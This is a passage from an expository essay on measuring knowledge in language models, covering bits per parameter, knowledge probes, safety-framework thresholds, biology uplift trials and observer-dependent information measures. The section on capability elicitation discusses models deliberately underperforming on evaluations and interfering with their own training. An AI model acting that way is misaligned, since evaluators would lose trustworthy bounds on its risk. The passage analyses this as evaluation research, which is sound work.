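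Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, instead compress the weights of a finished model, for example by storing each with fewer digits, and measure how far they can go before the model's loss rises by a set amount. A model that depends on precise values in many weights can't be compressed far. In the underlying theory, compressibility depends on what share of the possible weight settings would make nearly the same predictions. If one setting in 1,024 would, it takes 10 bits to specify such a setting.

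The experiments used models from the Pythia series with up to 6.9 billion weights, saved at many points in training. Models with higher complexity on the theoretical measure were generally harder to compress, and when the compression method was rounding the weights, the relation was linear over much of training. This gives a finished model's complexity in bits but doesn't divide those bits into grammar, reasoning and facts, so researchers who want to count facts have to control what the model learns.

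### Counting the facts in a model's weights

Mutual information can't measure how much a model has stored about the world unless someone specifies what the facts could have been. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, solved this by inventing the facts. Each fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a made-up person's name, "birthday" and "October 2, 1996". They generated up to 20 million people with six attributes each, chose the values at random, and wrote them out as short biographies. They trained language models only on these biographies.

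Because the values are random, a model can't infer them from general knowledge and has to store them. The experimenters also know how many bits there are to store. If each person's birth city is one of 200 equally likely cities, it carries 7.6 bits. If a trained model needs only 0.6 bits on average to encode the right city given the name, its weights must store the other 7 bits per person, or 7 million bits for a million people. Allen-Zhu and Li's full calculation also includes the names and the list of possible values, and it gives the fewest bits a model could be storing, given its accuracy.

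They found that the total grew in proportion to the number of weights, reaching about 2 bits per weight. This held for networks of different depths and widths and for different kinds of invented data. It also held when they rounded each weight to 8 bits, so facts took up about a quarter of the available storage. Rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per weight.

At two bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, but their estimate of that knowledge is rough and based on word counts.

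A model can store 2 bits per parameter under good conditions, which ordinary training rarely provides. Training has to present each fact about 1,000 times to reach this rate. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. Other text in the training data can reduce it much further. When useless biographies made up seven-eighths of the tokens, the models stored only a twentieth as much of the useful knowledge, again at 100 exposures. Adding a special token to the start of every useful text reduced this loss to a factor of two. Multiplying a commercial model's parameter count by 2 bits therefore estimates the most it could store, which may be far more than it does store.

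Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* They trained small language models, of up to about 20 million parameters, on strings of random tokens. These strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The models could store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter.

The two figures measure different things. A model can complete a memorised string by continuing it from the beginning, but Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to connect a name to a value however the sentences were worded or ordered. It isn't surprising that a model can store fewer bits when it has to do this.

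With ordinary text, a low loss can come from memory or from a general grasp of the language. Morris and colleagues separate the two with a reference model that has learned the general patterns. They count as memorised only the bits that the model saves on a training text beyond those the reference model saves. As they enlarged the training set past a model's capacity, the model memorised less of each text and began to rely on general patterns. A low loss on well-known text is therefore poor evidence about stored facts without such a comparison.

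### Estimating capacity from obscure questions

Neither method works on a finished commercial model, because its training data are secret. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) instead estimates a model's capacity from its answers to questions about obscure facts. The idea is that a model can't work out the year a small museum opened by reasoning, so it has to store the year. If the museum could have opened in any of about 500 years, that takes about 9 bits.

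Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty and later removed 89 that were ambiguous or wrong. Li set the levels using six models of increasing size. For example, a question belongs to the fourth level if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third doesn't. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.910$). Five of the models used to set the levels are among the 93, which improves the fit a little, but the result is almost the same when Li predicts each model's size from the others.

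At 9 bits each, the 1,311 remaining questions contain about 12,000 bits, while a model with a trillion parameters could hold two trillion bits at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate. The test is therefore a small sample of what a model has stored. Li reports the result as the size of an open model with the same score, not as a number of bits.

This size is very uncertain for closed models. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) examined the first version of the study, which had estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. They found that the code replaced negative scores with zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, though they don't trust that figure either. In a reply, Li agreed that the method couldn't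 yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. The estimate in the revised version is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

The relation between size and accuracy in open models survived the criticism. So did the finding that newer models store hardly any more obscure facts than older models of the same size. At a fixed size, accuracy on Li's questions rose by only 0.13 points a month between 2023 and 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Developers have learned to get much more reasoning out of the same number of parameters, but not more stored facts. This second finding matters more for the idea of a single score of ability, because a score that combined reasoning and stored facts would hide the difference between them.

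### What a total in bits leaves out

Two models can store the same number of bits and have no facts in common. One could store 14 billion bits of football results and the other 14 billion bits of chemistry. The number of bits is a poor guide to which facts a model stores, because that depends on what its training text repeats. Thousands of documents mention a famous bridge, for example, but few of them say when it opened. Li found that models recognised 57% of researchers in information retrieval but only 18% of those in computer architecture, although the first group contained just seven people. On questions about well-known places and institutions, the models were right about names 73% of the time and about founding years 47% of the time.

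A total also weights every bit equally. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, a useless random string counts for as much as a medical fact of the same length. Allen-Zhu and Li checked that people could retrieve the stored facts by fine-tuning the models to answer questions, but the number of bits alone wouldn't have shown this.

Some stored facts may never appear in a model's answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51% on Li's questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%. At the fifth level of difficulty, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the earlier model. Sonnet 4 may have known many of the answers, but its score doesn't show whether it refused or didn't know. Scores can also depend on whether a model reasons before answering. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17 points higher when it could, although the average gain across 30 such comparisons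 was only about 2 points. Reasoning adds no facts to the weights, so the extra correct answers must have come from facts already there or from better guesses.

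## The view that performance on tasks is what counts

Whether to release a model depends on what people could do with its help, and the most direct way to find out is to set tasks and score the results. A total in bits is of little help in making this decision, and on this view it is worth measuring only if it predicts those scores.

Two models that Anthropic released in November 2026 show the appeal of this view. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, so anyone can use it, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A probe trained on the shared network's activations should find about the same knowledge in both. But if the safeguards work, someone planning an attack would get much less help from Fable than from Mythos, and measuring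 that difference requires a test of behaviour.

Accuracy is also easy to measure, even for a closed model, because an evaluator needs only the answers. It isn't affected by differences in how tokenizers split text, which distorted the comparison of models by information capacity. Human experts can take the same test as the models, whereas scoring a person in bits would mean asking for a probability with every answer. But accuracy is less useful than V-information for comparing datasets, as Ethayarajh and colleagues argue.

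### Three models that are right 80% of the time

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, and the right answer is "yes" half the time. Guessing at even odds costs 1 bit per question. Each model is right 80% of the time, but they differ in how much probability they give to the answers they choose:

| Model | Probability given to its chosen answer | Accuracy | Bits needed per question | Bits saved over guessing |
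|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 0.8 | 80% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| B | Always 0.99 | 80% | 1.34 | −0.34 |
| C | 0.99 on half the questions, 0.61 on the rest | 80% | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Model B does worse than guessing because one in five of its answers is wrong, and each wrong answer adds 6.6 bits of loss. An evaluator can fix this by dividing B's log-odds by about 3.3, which turns every probability of 0.99 into 0.8. B's top answers don't change, so its accuracy stays at 80%, but it now does 0.28 bits per question better than guessing, exactly as A does. The original gap of 0.62 bits came entirely from B's overconfidence. If the observer's predictive family includes this kind of rescaling, A and B have the same V-information.

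Rescaling can't make A or B as good as C. Model C is right on 99% of the questions where it is confident and on 61% of the others, so its probabilities indicate which answers are likely to be wrong. If an expert who never makes mistakes has time to check half the answers, they can check C's uncertain ones and end up with 99.5% correct. With A or B, they can only pick answers at random, which gives 90%.

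Accuracy is therefore the right measure for someone who must act on every answer and for whom all mistakes are equally bad. Bits are more useful to someone who can check some answers or weight them differently. An evaluator who compares log losses without rescaling may mistake a model's overconfidence for ignorance.

### How accuracy depends on the test

Measuring accuracy does not require choosing a family of predictors, as V-information does, but an evaluator still has to choose a procedure for getting answers. That choice can change the result as much as the choice of probe does, so accuracy is not necessarily more objective.

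Suppose, for example, that the evaluator samples each answer from the model's probabilities instead of taking the more probable one. Model A then gives its preferred answer only 80% of the time, and its accuracy drops to 68%. Model B's accuracy drops only to 79.4%. This test would rank B well above A, although the two prefer the right answer equally often.

What a score means also depends on the format of the answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used several tests that require the model to pick every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10. Marking statements at random succeeds one time in 16 on the shortest lists and one time in 1,024 on the longest. A score of 25%, which is no better than guessing on ordinary four-option questions, would be well above chance on these tests.

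Developers can also let a model use more computation on each question. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports results on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's changes to real software are good enough to accept. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at its second-highest effort setting and lower at the highest, where the average task cost $44.70. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at a medium setting, so the difference in settings may explain some of the eight-point gap.

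Which model does better can depend even on how the work is scored. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 meets the written requirements more often than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 ranks slightly higher when graders compare the two models' work directly.

Access to tools can change what a test measures, and web access can easily turn a test of knowledge into a test of searching. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that the models they tested averaged 10.7% when working alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, and the best model reached 21.1%. People with little knowledge of biology, working with several models and the web, reached 27.8% on the questions they were given. Some of this gain may have come from better use of what the models knew. But a few participants found exam questions posted online in full, so the researchers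 stopped collecting answers early.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks

The most important use of task scores is in the safety frameworks that AI companies apply before releasing a model. These frameworks define levels of danger by what a model would let someone do. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for each type of risk. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development.

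In practice, a test result rarely settles whether a model has reached a given level of ability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert opinion, it could not rule out Critical abilities in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI treated this uncertainty as reason enough to respond, which makes sense when the tests can't give a clear answer.

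Anthropic assesses chemical and biological weapons risk at two levels, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the second judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It also expected that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Claude Opus 5, released the following month, Anthropic relied partly on the reasoning that the new model was no more capable overall than one it had already assessed.

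*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a later exercise in which teams of experts spent 16 hours on difficult biology problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what result would have met that threshold. The criticism is fair, because task scores can be tied to a threshold in principle, but if nobody states the number beforehand, the decision still depends on judgment.

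Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of whom were at Amazon when they did the research, set out their criteria explicitly in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and uplift is how much better people do with a model than with other public tools. The researchers had people with a little scientific training write plans for imaginary attacks. One group used only ordinary internet search, another used a model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts who didn't know which group had written each plan graded it for accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

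To count as material, the uplift had to be statistically significant and large enough to matter. In all four areas, the model's instructions were sometimes as good as an expert teacher's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks. Good instructions alone evidently don't show that people will do better with them, which is a strong reason to test people too.

### Trials with novices

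The earliest trials of this kind found little benefit from using a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet in planning biological threats. Models then improved quickly. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Companies had been able to argue that a model was safe because it did worse than experts on such tests, but that was becoming harder to argue.

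Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether these scores carried over to a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to have only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks representing the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks.

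Zhang, Knight and colleagues ran a similar comparison entirely on computers, with eight sets of biology problems. Ten participants without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice tests, switching between working with and without models. Another 47, who could program, were each assigned to one condition for longer problems. The two studies gave very different results:

| Study | Measure | Internet only | With models |
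|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Completed all three central laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Hong and colleagues | Completed the cell-culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | All eight sets, adjusted average | about 5% | over 17% |

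Zhang, Knight and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with models. This figure appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. On three of the four tests where the researchers could compare the two groups, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

In the laboratory, only nine people completed the three central tasks, four with models and five without, far fewer than Hong and colleagues had planned for. With so few completions, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is compatible with models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps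 that the researchers tracked. The trial is decent evidence against a huge effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but it doesn't show that there was no effect.

One explanation for the gap between the studies is that laboratory work takes manual skill that text can't teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and found that this explains only part of the gap. In one task, according to the original records, 56 participants with models requested the right materials and 12 of them succeeded, which suggests that most failed at the practical work. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate for the practical work could be as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

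The models had often given wrong advice at this stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could easily have a different result. The trial's figure combines what the models knew, how well people used the models, and people's manual skill. An evaluator can't separate these without examining the intermediate steps.

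Novices often failed to get the best performance from the models, even on tasks that involved no laboratory work. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge, novices using models scored 42%, while the models alone scored 60%. Judging a model by performance therefore requires deciding whose performance counts. The models' own score better reflects their abilities, while the novices' score is closer to what an unskilled user would have achieved at the time.

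A trial result can still improve a decision about risk. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the central tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. It would be hard to make such a forecast from a probe's score in bits.

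Trials are slow, however. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and four major new models came out while it was running. METR estimates that it cost $1.9 million, about as much as creating a leading biology benchmark. METR suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model.

### When an elicited score bounds risk

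A low score is evidence of safety only if the evaluators brought out the model's best work. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper limit on how much harm a model could do in a particular setting. Such an evaluation has four steps:

1. The developer chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of security holes a model inserts into the company's code each month.
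2. The developer creates a safer task that requires similar abilities.
3. Evaluators try to get the best performance they can on that task.
4. The developer uses the result to estimate a limit on the real harm.

The limit holds only if the evaluators get at least as much out of the model as anyone will in use. For misuse by people, this depends mostly on how the evaluators' skill and effort compare with the misusers'. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who work alone. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are better at using models, so what they achieve is a reasonable upper limit on what the terrorists could.

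The laboratory trial measured roughly what beginners do with a model, and a determined attacker could do better. Participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

Establishing a limit is harder when the model may be underperforming, either on purpose or because it imitates people less capable than itself. Evaluators can fine-tune it on examples of good performance and then test it on new tasks. Redwood Research argues that this works if the model underperforms on the training tasks as well as the test tasks, better performance leads to a better training score, and training removes the underperformance.

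Any of these can fail. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model holds back on only one task, and that task is in the test set, training never corrects the problem. Good examples may also be hard to produce. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to copy the humans could have made them worse. If a model holds back only rarely, this barely affects its training score, even though a single success at the task might be enough to cause harm.

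A capable enough model might also interfere with its own training, for example by never trying the strategies that training would reward. Redwood Research is more worried about ordinary failures, such as having too few examples. Researchers can check a method by applying it to models they have trained to hide an ability, though a real model might hide one differently.

Even a sound limit applies only to the conditions the evaluators tested. Other people may later find better prompts, build better tools around the model or fine-tune it more effectively. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and tighten its safeguards if the scores rise, but it can't take back weights it has already published.

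## Whether the choice of observer makes the number arbitrary

Anyone who measures usable information has to choose which predictors to allow, how many examples to train them on and how to train them. For program lengths, they also have to choose a programming language. The serious objection is that these choices can lead two reasonable observers to disagree about which of two models holds more information. Different numbers alone would be harmless, just as temperatures differ in Celsius and Fahrenheit but the hotter of two days is the same on both scales.

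The earlier coin-toss example of V-information can produce such a disagreement. The label $Y$ records whether two fair tosses differ. Suppose one model's representation contains both tosses, while another's contains only a copy of $Y$ that is wrong one time in ten. A logistic probe gets 0 bits from the first representation and 0.53 from the second, while a small neural network gets 1 bit and 0.53. Both measurements are correct, but they rank the two models in opposite orders.

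### How the amount of data changes a ranking

The number of training examples can have the same effect. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot a probe's expected loss on new data, $L(n)$, against the number of labelled examples it trained on, $n$. Several familiar measures come from this one curve. The usual probe score is its height at a chosen $n$. Mutual information depends on the height it approaches as $n$ grows without limit, if the probe is flexible enough. The expected length of an online code is the area under the curve up to $n$:

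$$\text{code length}(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(i).$$

They use a larger version of the coin example to show why rankings can reverse. Each input is a row of, say, 100 coin tosses, and the label depends on whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of heads. One representation is the raw tosses, and the other is a copy of the label that is wrong one time in ten. A learner that treats the raw examples as equations needs about 100 of them to work out the subset. Those labels take 1 bit each, and later labels take no bits because the learner makes no more mistakes. With the noisy copy, each label takes 0.47 bits, however many labels there are. The noisy copy therefore gives the shorter code up to about 213 labels, and the raw tosses do after that.

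Whitney and colleagues found a similar reversal in ELMo, using Voita and Titov's part-of-speech task and probe design. Layer 0 is the context-free input layer. The code lengths appear to be in nats, which doesn't affect the order.

| Labels | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Probe loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 | Code length | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | Probe loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
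| 474,838 | Code length | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

Layer 0 has the shortest code with 461 labels but by far the longest with 474,838. With 461 labels, the probe on layer 1 already predicts as well as the one on layer 0, but its code is longer because the code length includes the losses from when the probe had seen even fewer labels.

### Fixing the loss instead of the data

Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss, $\varepsilon$, and measuring what it takes to reach it. Surplus description length (SDL) adds up only the loss above the target, and sample complexity is the number of examples needed to get there:

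$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\bigl(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{SC}(\varepsilon) = \min\{\,n : L(n) \leq \varepsilon\,\}.$$

If we treat the two learners' losses in the eight-label example as averages and set a target of 0.2 bits, the faster learner's surplus is about 2.0 bits and the slower one's is 4.3. Labels that arrive after a learner has reached the target add nothing to its surplus, so the result no longer depends on the size of the researcher's dataset.

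For ELMo, no layer reached the target of 0.1 with 461 labels, so the method gave only lower bounds. This is an advantage over code length, which ranked the layers anyway. With the full dataset, the surplus was 2,765 for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2, while layer 0 still hadn't reached the target. Layer 1 needed about 238,000 labels and layer 2 about 475,000. These counts are approximate because the researchers tested only selected dataset sizes.

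The choice of target loss can also reverse a ranking, however. Whitney and colleagues compared representations of handwritten digits from two networks, one trained to classify photographs and one trained to generate digits. With 60 labels, the probe's loss was 0.70 on the digit generator's representation and 0.88 on the photograph classifier's, so the digit generator ranks higher if the target is 0.75. If the target is 0.1, the photograph classifier ranks higher, because the probe needed 3,395 labels on its representation and hadn't reached the target on the digit generator's after nearly 32,000.

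Setting the target at the lowest possible loss would remove this choice, but Pimentel and Cotterell show that the surplus can then be infinite. Training can keep refining a probe's continuous weights forever. In many standard models, the probe's excess loss after $n$ examples shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. The surplus adds up these losses, and the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit. Excess description length avoids this by subtracting the loss that the final model achieves on new data, but Donoway and colleagues make explicit that the result still depends on the training algorithm.

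### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell include the observer's limited experience in the definition of information. Their observer is a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each possible setting of its predictor's weights, and updates these probabilities as it sees examples. After $N$ examples, $d_N$, the information that a representation $R$ gives the agent about a label $Y$ is

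$$I_\theta(R \to Y \mid d_N) = H_\theta(Y \mid d_N) - H_\theta(Y \mid R, d_N).$$

Each term is the average number of bits needed to encode the true labels using the agent's current predictions. Because the average is over what really happens, an agent can't gain information just by becoming more confident.

This quantity can be negative. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but an agent starts by believing that they match two times in three. Without seeing the first coin, the agent needs 1 bit to encode the second. After seeing the first, it needs 1.085 bits on average, so the quantity is −0.085 bits. V-information would be zero here because it assumes the observer already uses the best predictor available, which in this case ignores the first coin.

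With unlimited data, and under some technical conditions, Bayesian mutual information approaches ordinary mutual information if the agent's prior allows for the true distribution. If the prior rules out the true distribution, the measure approaches V-information for the predictors that the prior allows. The two older measures are therefore limiting cases of Bayesian mutual information, for observers who have nothing left to learn from more data.

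Pimentel and Cotterell measured how much information different representations gave at 50 dataset sizes for each task in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. When the task was to label the grammatical relations between English words and there was very little data, BERT, ALBERT and a third similar model gave negative information, while fastText's context-free vectors gave positive information. With plenty of data, ALBERT gave the most. The most informative representation for this task therefore depends on how much labelled data a researcher has.

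The definition makes the observer's experience explicit, but someone still has to choose the prior. The experiments used a weak prior that allowed very large weights, and they approximated the agent with a single trained network instead of averaging over all the weight settings to which the agent gave some probability. The negative values are partly due to these choices, since a stronger prior might have stopped the agent from overfitting.

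### Letting the use decide

One reply is that a number can depend on an observer without being arbitrary. Whether a French novel is informative depends on the reader, but for a given reader there is a right answer. Xu and colleagues consider it an advantage that V-information makes its assumptions explicit. If the measurement has a practical purpose, that purpose can determine which observer to use.

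This works best when someone already knows which predictor they will use. A developer might want to monitor a model with a linear probe on its activations because linear probes take little compute. Information that only a large network could extract is of no use to this developer. The purpose can also determine the target loss. In an example from Whitney and colleagues, an engineer who knows that 80% accuracy is enough for an object detector should choose the representation that reaches it with the fewest labels.

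An evaluator who specifies a linear probe as the observer would also have to specify how it is trained. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compared two linear probes trained in different ways. The median chance that a probe scored a random positive example above a random negative one was 0.814 for one and 0.944 for the other. Both probes belong to the same predictive family, so the definition of V-information doesn't distinguish between them. Finzi and colleagues note that one could account for training in their framework by restricting the observer to models that a given training procedure can reach.

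A user who writes prompts is harder to specify, because the observer would be the set of all prompts the user might try, and no evaluator can search them all. An attacker with a fixed computing budget is easier to define, but the result may depend heavily on the budget. When Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written in two orders, the difference in learnable structure between the two orders disappeared at small budgets. An evaluator who assumed too weak an attacker would have concluded that the order didn't matter.

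The same model can also have several observers, such as a developer with a linear monitor and an attacker who can fine-tune the weights. If these observers rank two models differently, both rankings are correct and an evaluator should report both. This reply doesn't help a researcher who asks what a model knows about grammar with no particular use in mind. Choosing linear probes by default doesn't solve the problem, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to treat linearly encoded knowledge as special. When they adapted a seven-billion-weight model to mathematics by training only its output layer, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than others they had found.

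### Invariance up to a constant

Measures based on program length have a mathematical defence that V-information lacks. Let $C_M(T_\delta)$ be the length of the shortest program that reaches score $\delta$ on task $T$ when it runs on machine $M$, where a machine can be a programming language. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that for any two universal machines there is a constant $\alpha$ such that, for every task and score,

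$$\bigl|\,C_{M_1}(T_\delta) - C_{M_2}(T_\delta)\,\bigr| \leq \alpha.$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. A universal machine can imitate any other, so someone can write a program for $M_1$ that simulates $M_2$.
2. Adding this simulator to the shortest program for $M_2$ gives a program that does the same task on $M_1$.
3. The shortest program for $M_1$ is therefore longer by at most the simulator's length, plus a little to join the parts. The same argument works in the other direction.

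The constant depends on the two machines but not on the task. V-information has no such guarantee because a linear probe can't simulate a neural network. In the coin example, changing the probe changed the result from none of the available information to all of it.

The guarantee is only useful when the constant is small compared with the difference being measured. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python as their machine and don't count the length of any software library. Their scripts alone, without data or trained weights, are between 2,080 and 8,376 bits long, depending on the method. In one of their most striking results, a 4,358-bit program raises a 32-billion-weight model to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Much of that program is probably ordinary code for loading and running the model, and rewriting it in another language could easily change its length by a thousand bits.

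On a machine without Python or its libraries, the simulator would probably take millions of bits, so the theorem would allow almost any change to a figure of a few thousand. In practice, a new language would often add about the same overhead to two similar programs and leave their order unchanged. But nothing guarantees this, since a library might contain most of the code one program needs and little of what the other needs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that someone could abuse their rule by putting a whole solution in a library, and say they didn't do this.

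The theorem also concerns the shortest possible programs, which no general procedure can find. Researchers know only the lengths of the programs they have found, so one model can look worse because nobody has found its best program. The theorem therefore gives little reason to trust a ranking based on a difference of one or two kilobits, but it gives good support to conclusions based on very large differences. For example, before its developers' later rounds of training, one model with three billion weights needed about 50 billion bits to reach its best score on the same mathematics problems. No ordinary change of language would make that comparable to a few thousand bits.

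### Reporting a curve

Researchers can also avoid choosing a single observer by reporting results for many. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length, because they found no principled way to pick one length and one score. If one model's curve is better everywhere, the ranking is the same for every observer on the curve. If the curves cross, the better model depends on which side of the crossing the observer is on. For ELMo, plotting the full curve is more informative than either of the two code-length rankings, since readers can look up the result for the number of labels they have.

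However, a curve usually varies only one choice. The loss curves of Whitney and colleagues vary the amount of data but keep the same probe and training method, and a different probe might give curves that cross elsewhere or not at all. Whitney and colleagues suggest combining several learning algorithms to reduce this dependence. The curves of Vergara-Browne and colleagues already combine methods in a similar way, taking the best programs found by prompting, training on selected examples and adding small sets of new weights. A model then looks bad only if all these methods fail on it, but the curve still depends on which methods the researchers tried.

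### Whether rankings survive a change of observer

The objection matters more in practice the more often reasonable observers disagree. Studies of models for images and biological data give mixed evidence, though they use accuracy and similar scores instead of bits. *GENEB* (2026) compared linear and neural-network probes on 11 models of DNA and found the same top five with both. The neural-network probes scored only slightly higher on average.

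Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, tested 100 image models on satellite and aerial pictures. They compared a linear probe with one that classifies each picture by its five most similar training examples. Seven models ranked in the top ten with both probes, but roughly one pair of models in five changed order between the two rankings. For example, DINOv3 ViT-L/16 ranked well above Panopticon with the linear probe and well below it with the other. Some of these differences may be noise, because the margins of error of the ten best models under the linear probe overlapped in 73% of comparisons.

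Rankings can be much less stable when the data change. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) trained probes on blood-cell images from one source and tested them on images from others. All the linear probes did very well on the original source, but their rankings of 15 models there correlated at only 0.13 to 0.38 with the rankings on the most different source. Rankings obtained by classifying each image according to its most similar training image carried over better on average. An evaluator who tried several linear probes on the original images could easily have mistaken their high scores for evidence that the ranking was reliable.

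To settle the question for language models, researchers would have to measure the same models in bits with observers that differ in predictive family, amount of data and training method. They should choose the observers before seeing the results, so that they can't keep only those that agree. They would also need to repeat each measurement with different samples and random starting points, to distinguish real changes in the models' ranking from noise. If one model scored higher than the others with every observer, researchers could reasonably say, without naming an observer, that it makes more information available.

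Some comparisons already come close to passing this test. When Voita and Titov compared trained ELMo with a mostly random version, their two codes almost always agreed. The difference between ELMo's first and second layers is much less secure, because it shrank for part of speech when Hewitt and colleagues gave the probe the input layer as well.

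## Whether information that can be decoded is knowledge the model has

Even if every observer found the same number of bits in a representation, people could still disagree about whether the model knows that information. A probe may pick up information that never affects anything the model does, so probing can overestimate what the model knows. Tests of behaviour can underestimate it, because a model may hold a fact that its answers don't show.

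### Ranking answers that the model doesn't give

Gekhman and colleagues designed *Inside-Out* to look for facts of the second kind. They measure knowledge with $K$, the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a scoring function scores the correct answer higher. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal function, which uses the model's activations, has a statistically significantly higher average $K$ than every external function, which uses only the model's output probabilities.

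The first of the three external functions was the probability that the model generates the answer, and the second was the same probability adjusted for the answer's length. The third was the probability the model gave to "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer was correct. The internal function was a linear probe.

The models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because these have one clear answer and are hard to guess. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma confused the two:

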